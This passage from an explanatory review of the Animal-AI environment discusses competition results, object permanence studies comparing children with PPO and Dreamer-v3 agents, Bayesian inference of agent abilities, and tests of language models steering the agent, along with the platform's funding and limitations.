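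Other differences worked against Dreamer-v3. It trained for 12 million steps, about a sixth as many as the 2019 winner, Trrrrr. Its images were 64 × 64 pixels, smaller than the competition's, so a distant sphere covered fewer pixels. Its curriculum consisted of the test variants, whereas Trrrrr trained on arenas designed by hand around its weaknesses. PPO had a more basic handicap because, in the 2023 account, it observed the Testbed through 15 rays covering 60 degrees, and many tasks place objects above or below those rays.

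The arena had also changed. The developers warn in Animal-AI's change log that agents trained on versions before 3.0 may perform differently because of the new handling and graphics. Agents now stop more quickly, which probably makes it easier to steer between death zones. The U- and L-shaped blocks are lighter, which affects tasks that use them as tools.

Dreamer-v3's 25th place shows that practising on the test tasks for 12 million steps did not bring it up to the level of the best 2019 agents, which had never seen those tasks. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that better training could change this. The ranking does not measure how Dreamer-v3 would have done in the competition.

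The hand-coded agent, which drives towards food and turns when it gets stuck, ranked 27th, ahead of more than half the field. It did no training, so the published tasks gave it no advantage, but its rays identified which objects were food, while the 2019 entrants had to work that out from pixels. In the 2023 results, it passed a larger share of the lights-out level than children did, although it has no memory and cannot see when the lights are off. The comparison is rough because the children played only four tasks from that level, but it suggests that many tasks meant to require an internal model of the arena can be passed without one.

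Voudouris and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and wrote that children were 47 times more likely to pass than chance. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of probabilities is smaller. In the model, the random agent's odds of passing a level 1 task are 0.048, a probability of 0.048/1.048, or about 4.6%. Multiplying those odds by 47.2 gives 2.28, a probability of about 70%, so children were about 15 times as likely to pass as the random agent. The same calculation gives 52% for Trrrrr, 24% for Dreamer-v3, 23% for the hand-coded agent and 3% for PPO.

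According to the model, players were most likely to pass level 6, where familiar tasks appear in new colours, and least likely to pass level 9, which is about amounts of food. The level numbers are therefore not a reliable scale of difficulty, although the competition ranked the ten levels from easiest to hardest.

### Plans and deliveries

In 2019 Beyret and colleagues planned to add liquids, soft bodies and ropes, which are common in animal experiments. None of these appears in the release notes. An experimenter who wants a string-pulling task still has to use a block as a hook, and many children failed the task in that form.

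They also planned to put several agents together so that researchers could study social behaviour. Build 4.4.0 added this in 2026. Agents can belong to teams and detect one another with their rays. But the play mode for people and the prototype for language models still support only one agent. A child can't yet share an arena with a trained agent, which rules out most experiments on cooperation between the two.

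The more modest plans of 2023 were more successful. The data zones, fuller logs and a hollow box that the agent can push were all planned for "Animal-AI 4" and were added during 2024. Arenas of different sizes were on the same list, but in the 2025 paper they were still only planned, along with new textures for the walls and floor.

### How unusual is it?

Voudouris and colleagues call Animal-AI unique in serving both comparative cognition and AI. Their 2025 paper compares eleven environments on whether they are freely available, allow custom experiments, include a library of animal experiments and have active maintainers. Only Animal-AI meets all four criteria.

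The result depends heavily on the library criterion. Without it, MiniWorld, MineRL and ThreeDWorld would also qualify, and ThreeDWorld already serves both AI researchers and human psychologists. The library is still an advantage, because it spares researchers from having to turn published animal experiments into arenas, and it contains thousands of tasks beyond the original 900.

Among AI environments, DeepMind Lab is the closest rival to Animal-AI. It has three-dimensional physics, and researchers have used it to compare exploration in children and agents. Experimenters have to write its tasks in Lua, a programming language that few psychologists know, whereas an Animal-AI arena is a short text file. By January 2025, DeepMind Lab's public code had gone two years without an update.

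The closest alternative to Animal-AI for studying animals is APExplorer 3D, a virtual environment in which chimpanzees have searched for hidden fruit. It doesn't let other researchers design their own experiments, and its developers have not used it to test computational models. But Animal-AI's three demonstration experiments did not include any non-human animals.

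## What researchers have used Animal-AI to measure

Researchers have tested object permanence in Animal-AI more thoroughly than any other ability. Only 90 of the Testbed's files test it, and the children in the 2022 study played four of them. That is too few to tell whether a player knows that hidden food still exists or has a habit that happens to lead to the right place.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a piece of food that rolls left and disappears behind a wall. An agent that keeps track of the hidden food may still fail because it steers badly and runs out of time, and one that has lost track of it may pass because its training rewarded it for going forward and then turning left.

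Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) responded with a much larger battery in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. The battery, O-PIAAGETS, is named with a pun on the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. It has over 12,000 object permanence tasks, and a far larger set of basic tasks tests whether an agent can steer, climb ramps and stay out of danger.

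### Cups, holes and chicks

In 2024 the team tested learning agents on part of this battery. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose three experiments:

- **Cups**, from a set of tests for primates. Food drops into one of three walled areas, and the agent picks a ramp. It can't climb back out, so a wrong choice is final.
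- **Holes.** From the top of a large ramp, the agent watches food fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- **Chicks**, from an experiment with day-old chicks. The agent is frozen while food rolls away from the centre. In some versions the lights go out before the food has clearly gone to one side, and when they come back on, the agent has to work out which wall could be hiding it.

Each experiment has control versions in which the walls are transparent or missing, or the holes are too shallow to hide anything. An agent that passes the controls but fails the tests can navigate the ramps, so it probably fails because objects are hidden from view.

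Comparing results across the experiments can also show when an agent is relying on a simple rule. An agent that goes to the last place it saw food will do well with cups and holes, but not when the lights go out. One that looks behind the biggest wall will pass many chick tasks, but the rule won't help it with the three cups, which have walls of equal size, or the holes, which have no walls.

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues trained five agents with PPO and five with Dreamer-v3, on five different curricula, and tested them on 4,202 tasks. Thirty children aged 4 to 7 played 38 hidden-food tasks in a Cambridge laboratory after a practice round. The team also used a hand-written agent that approaches food, avoids danger and goes round walls, but has no memory. They would count a score as robust evidence of object permanence only if it exceeded the scores of both this agent and random play.

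The table shows the percentage of tasks passed by a selection of players.

| Player | Basic tasks | Cups: visible / hidden | Holes: visible / hidden | Chicks: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |
| Hand-written agent | 99 | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and control tasks | 18 | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic tasks only | 80 | 4 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 13 / 7 |
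| PPO, trained on basic tasks only | 75 | 5 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |

The clearest result comes from the tasks with holes, where the Dreamer-v3 agent trained on basic and control tasks did as well as the children when the food stayed visible. When the food was out of sight, the agent's score fell from 70% to 6%, while the children's hardly changed.

The chick tasks show that beating random play isn't enough evidence of even early object permanence. On the hidden version, the best Dreamer-v3 agent passed 25%, about eight times the random score, but the hand-written agent passed 49% with no memory.

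The main weakness of the study is the training. The Dreamer-v3 agent that did well with visible holes passed only 18% of the basic tasks, although it had trained on all of them. The Dreamer-v3 agent with the longest training, 10 million steps that included 300 of the hidden-food tests, passed under 2% of all tasks, while random agents passed 9%, so its training failed for reasons unrelated to hidden food. The same problem makes the cup results uninformative, since the learning agents could rarely get the food even when they could see it.

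The control data for the children are also limited. The children played only one cup control, during practice, and probably did worse on it than on the real tests because they were still learning to steer. So the study shows that none of these ten agents had object permanence, but it is weak evidence that PPO or Dreamer-v3 could not learn it. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and curricula they used.

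### Working backwards from scores to abilities

Burden and colleagues used statistics to try to separate the possible causes of a failure. They describe each task by its demands, such as how far away the food is, and assume that each agent has hidden abilities measured on the same scales. A "linking function" turns the gap between ability and demand into a probability of success. They then work backwards from an agent's passes and failures to infer the abilities that best explain them.

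Their simplest model has two abilities, navigation (*N*) and vision (*V*). Leaving out noise and any preference for left or right, the probability of passing is

σ(*N* − *D*(1 + *b*/2)) × σ(*V* − *S*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*D* is the distance to the food. *b* is 0 if the food is in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to the side and 1 if it is behind. *S* is larger for smaller food. The two parts are multiplied because good steering can't make up for not seeing the food, or the reverse.

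For example, suppose an invented agent has *N* = 4 and *V* = 1.5. If food is straight ahead with *D* = 2 and *S* = 0.5, the navigation part is σ(2) = 0.88 and the vision part is σ(1) = 0.73. Multiplying these gives the agent about a 64% chance of passing. If the same food is behind the agent, the navigation part falls to σ(1) = 0.73 and the chance of passing to 53%. If the food is straight ahead at a distance of 5, the chance is 20%.

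A single failure to reach small, distant food doesn't show which ability an agent lacks. But if the agent regularly reaches large food at that distance, its navigation is probably fine and the problem is more likely its vision. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. Unlike most statistical methods in psychology, it doesn't require comparing the agent with a population of other players.

With both abilities at their maximum (5.3 and 1.9) and the easiest possible food, the formula gives only 87%, yet several competition entrants passed 99% of the tasks. The working code presumably rescales the numbers.

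Burden and colleagues applied the model to 68 competition entrants on 69 easy food-finding tasks. Two of them, Juohmaru and daydayup, had similar success rates of 54% and 52%. Juohmaru did worse as food got smaller or further away, while daydayup was affected mainly by size. The model therefore gave daydayup the higher navigation score, 3.5 against 2.5, but each score has an uncertainty of more than 1, so the difference is only suggestive. The model provided little information about Trrrrr, ironbar and three other entrants, because all five passed 99% of these easy tasks.

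For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the model predicted results on unseen tasks better than their average scores did. This doesn't prove that the inferred abilities are real, because nobody knows the entrants' true abilities.

To get round this, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on object permanence tasks. The other tried to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the results alone. Its descriptions were correct about 75% of the time, and it was especially good at finding a single weakness, such as poor eyesight, in an otherwise capable agent.

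The model failed to detect the two agents that were most important to detect, "fraudsters" that had no object permanence and simply went to where they had last seen the food. They passed 99% and 94% of the tasks, and the model gave them the same object permanence score as a perfect agent. Their strategy fails on the chick tasks, but the set contained only 36 chick tests of object permanence, compared with 359 cup tests, so the model gave those failures too little weight.

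The method therefore depends on someone thinking of the right shortcut beforehand and building it into the model. Burden and colleagues did not try it on children. It needs each player's results on many varied tasks, which are harder to collect from a young child than from software.

### Language models at the controls

The third line of work tests language models in the arena. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave each model three commands. "Go" moves the agent a chosen distance forwards or backwards, "Turn" rotates it by a chosen angle, and "Think" lets the model write down what it sees and plans to do. Software converts these commands into the step-by-step actions that Animal-AI expects. After the actions have run, the model gets one new image, its reward so far and its remaining health, and writes the next commands.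 It can look back at everything from the current episode, but not at earlier tasks.

Mecattaf and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks children had played in the 2022 study, with three attempts at each. The models passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2, which involve visible food and simple choices, and very few on later levels. They never did better than the ten best competition agents, and children beat them on every level. In a second experiment on the first three levels, the models also got a worked example with pictures, to match the video the children had watched. The example made no clear difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3.

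The models' poor results may not be due only to poor physical reasoning. Mecattaf and colleagues point to several problems with the controls. The agent keeps rolling after a "Go" command, so a model could line up with the food, narrowly miss it and roll past it. A model that turned 180 degrees saw nothing during the turn, including food at 90 degrees. To save money, the team also stopped each episode after 30 sets of commands, while children and trained agents could act at every step until time ran out.

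A score near zero under these conditions could mean either that a model doesn't understand hidden food or that it can't maneuver precisely enough to reach it. The sample is also small. Each level has only four tasks, and one extra pass in the 12 attempts raises a model's score by about eight percentage points.

Mecattaf and colleagues criticise ordinary benchmarks because their fixed questions can end up in a model's training data. Their own 40 tasks have the same problem, since they were also fixed and had been online for years. Possible contamination hardly matters when scores are this low, but it would matter for a strong model.

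Nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 scores don't cover newer models. The closest recent work on animal experiments, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), replaces the three-dimensional world with maps made of text characters. It adapts nine rodent experiments, including a water maze and a Skinner box, and cites the Animal-AI Testbed as a forerunner but doesn't use its software. The models had to discover the goal of each task from the rewards, as a rat would. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with a rodent figure of 78.9%. It scored 100% on the radial maze, where the best open-weight model scored 10%.

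The comparison with rodents is loose because Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published experiments with different procedures, and counted each model's best result from three ways of drawing the map. The default map of the water maze also marks the platform that is supposed to be hidden. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the 2024 Animal-AI scores as the limit of what language models can do. Bugaud also found that changes to the interface alone could raise one model's score from 20% to 57%, which supports the suspicion that the controls lowered the models' scores in Animal-AI.

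### Who uses Animal-AI, and who pays

Lucy Cheke and Konstantinos Voudouris co-wrote all the Animal-AI studies in this section so far. Cheke is one of the project's founders, and Voudouris joined it as a master's student in 2019. Jason Liu and Natasza Siwinska, who also co-wrote the 2024 object permanence study, had worked on the subject for their undergraduate dissertations.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe "a rich and active research community" around the software. They list ten papers that have used it, and at least five have Cheke, Voudouris or Matthew Crosby as an author. All the listed papers that compare or evaluate people and AI systems come from the team. Other researchers have mostly had different aims. For example, Lind and Vinken (2021) worked on associative learning in animals, and Freire and colleagues (2024) worked on new reinforcement learning designs. By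 contrast, *CogGym* (2026), a newer platform that gives the same experiments to AI models and people, has studies from more than 30 laboratories.

Several organisations have funded this research. According to Animal-AI's timeline, Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo won three years of funding in 2021 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build better tests of AI abilities. The Future of Life Institute and the European Union helped to fund the 2022 battery, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the 2024 object permanence study. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council contributed to both projects. Microsoft paid for the GPT-4o runs.

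### Does a pass mean the same thing in a machine?

A day-old chick has had almost no chance to learn how to find hidden objects, so its success at finding one is evidence about what it was born with. A machine's success may be due more to its training, because a trained network may have spent millions of steps in similar arenas, and a language model has been trained on text about hidden objects and perhaps about the test itself.

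The usual reply is that animal researchers have always had this problem. They still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects, so passing a test doesn't settle the mechanism in those cases either. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue for better experiments, which rule out other explanations and allow for the limits of the system under study.

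The visible-food controls were useful because they showed that one Dreamer-v3 agent could reach food in a hole but not food it had to remember. But controls work only against shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Animal researchers designed theirs around what animals do, and machines will find other shortcuts. Burden and colleagues invented the fraudsters' shortcut themselves and still failed to detect it from the results. It is therefore best to treat a pass in Animal-AI as a reason to run more controls.

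### A body without limbs

The agent in Animal-AI is a ball, so it can't do much of what animals do with paws, beaks and hands. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a project supported by McGill University, builds on Animal-AI and replaces the ball with an agent that has several limbs. It also includes randomised tests and a ready-made training curriculum, so that researchers can work on the agent instead of designing tasks.

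Voudouris, Slater and colleagues defend the simple body on practical grounds. Agents train faster with few actions, and children, adults and even primates can learn the controls quickly. Legs would also give agents another way to fail, and the 2024 agents struggled with basic tasks even with ball-shaped bodies.

The agent's ball-shaped body seems good enough for testing object permanence, because the agent only has to go to the right place. But in the string-pulling tasks used to test tool use, which many children failed in the 2022 study, the body interferes with the ability the task is supposed to measure.
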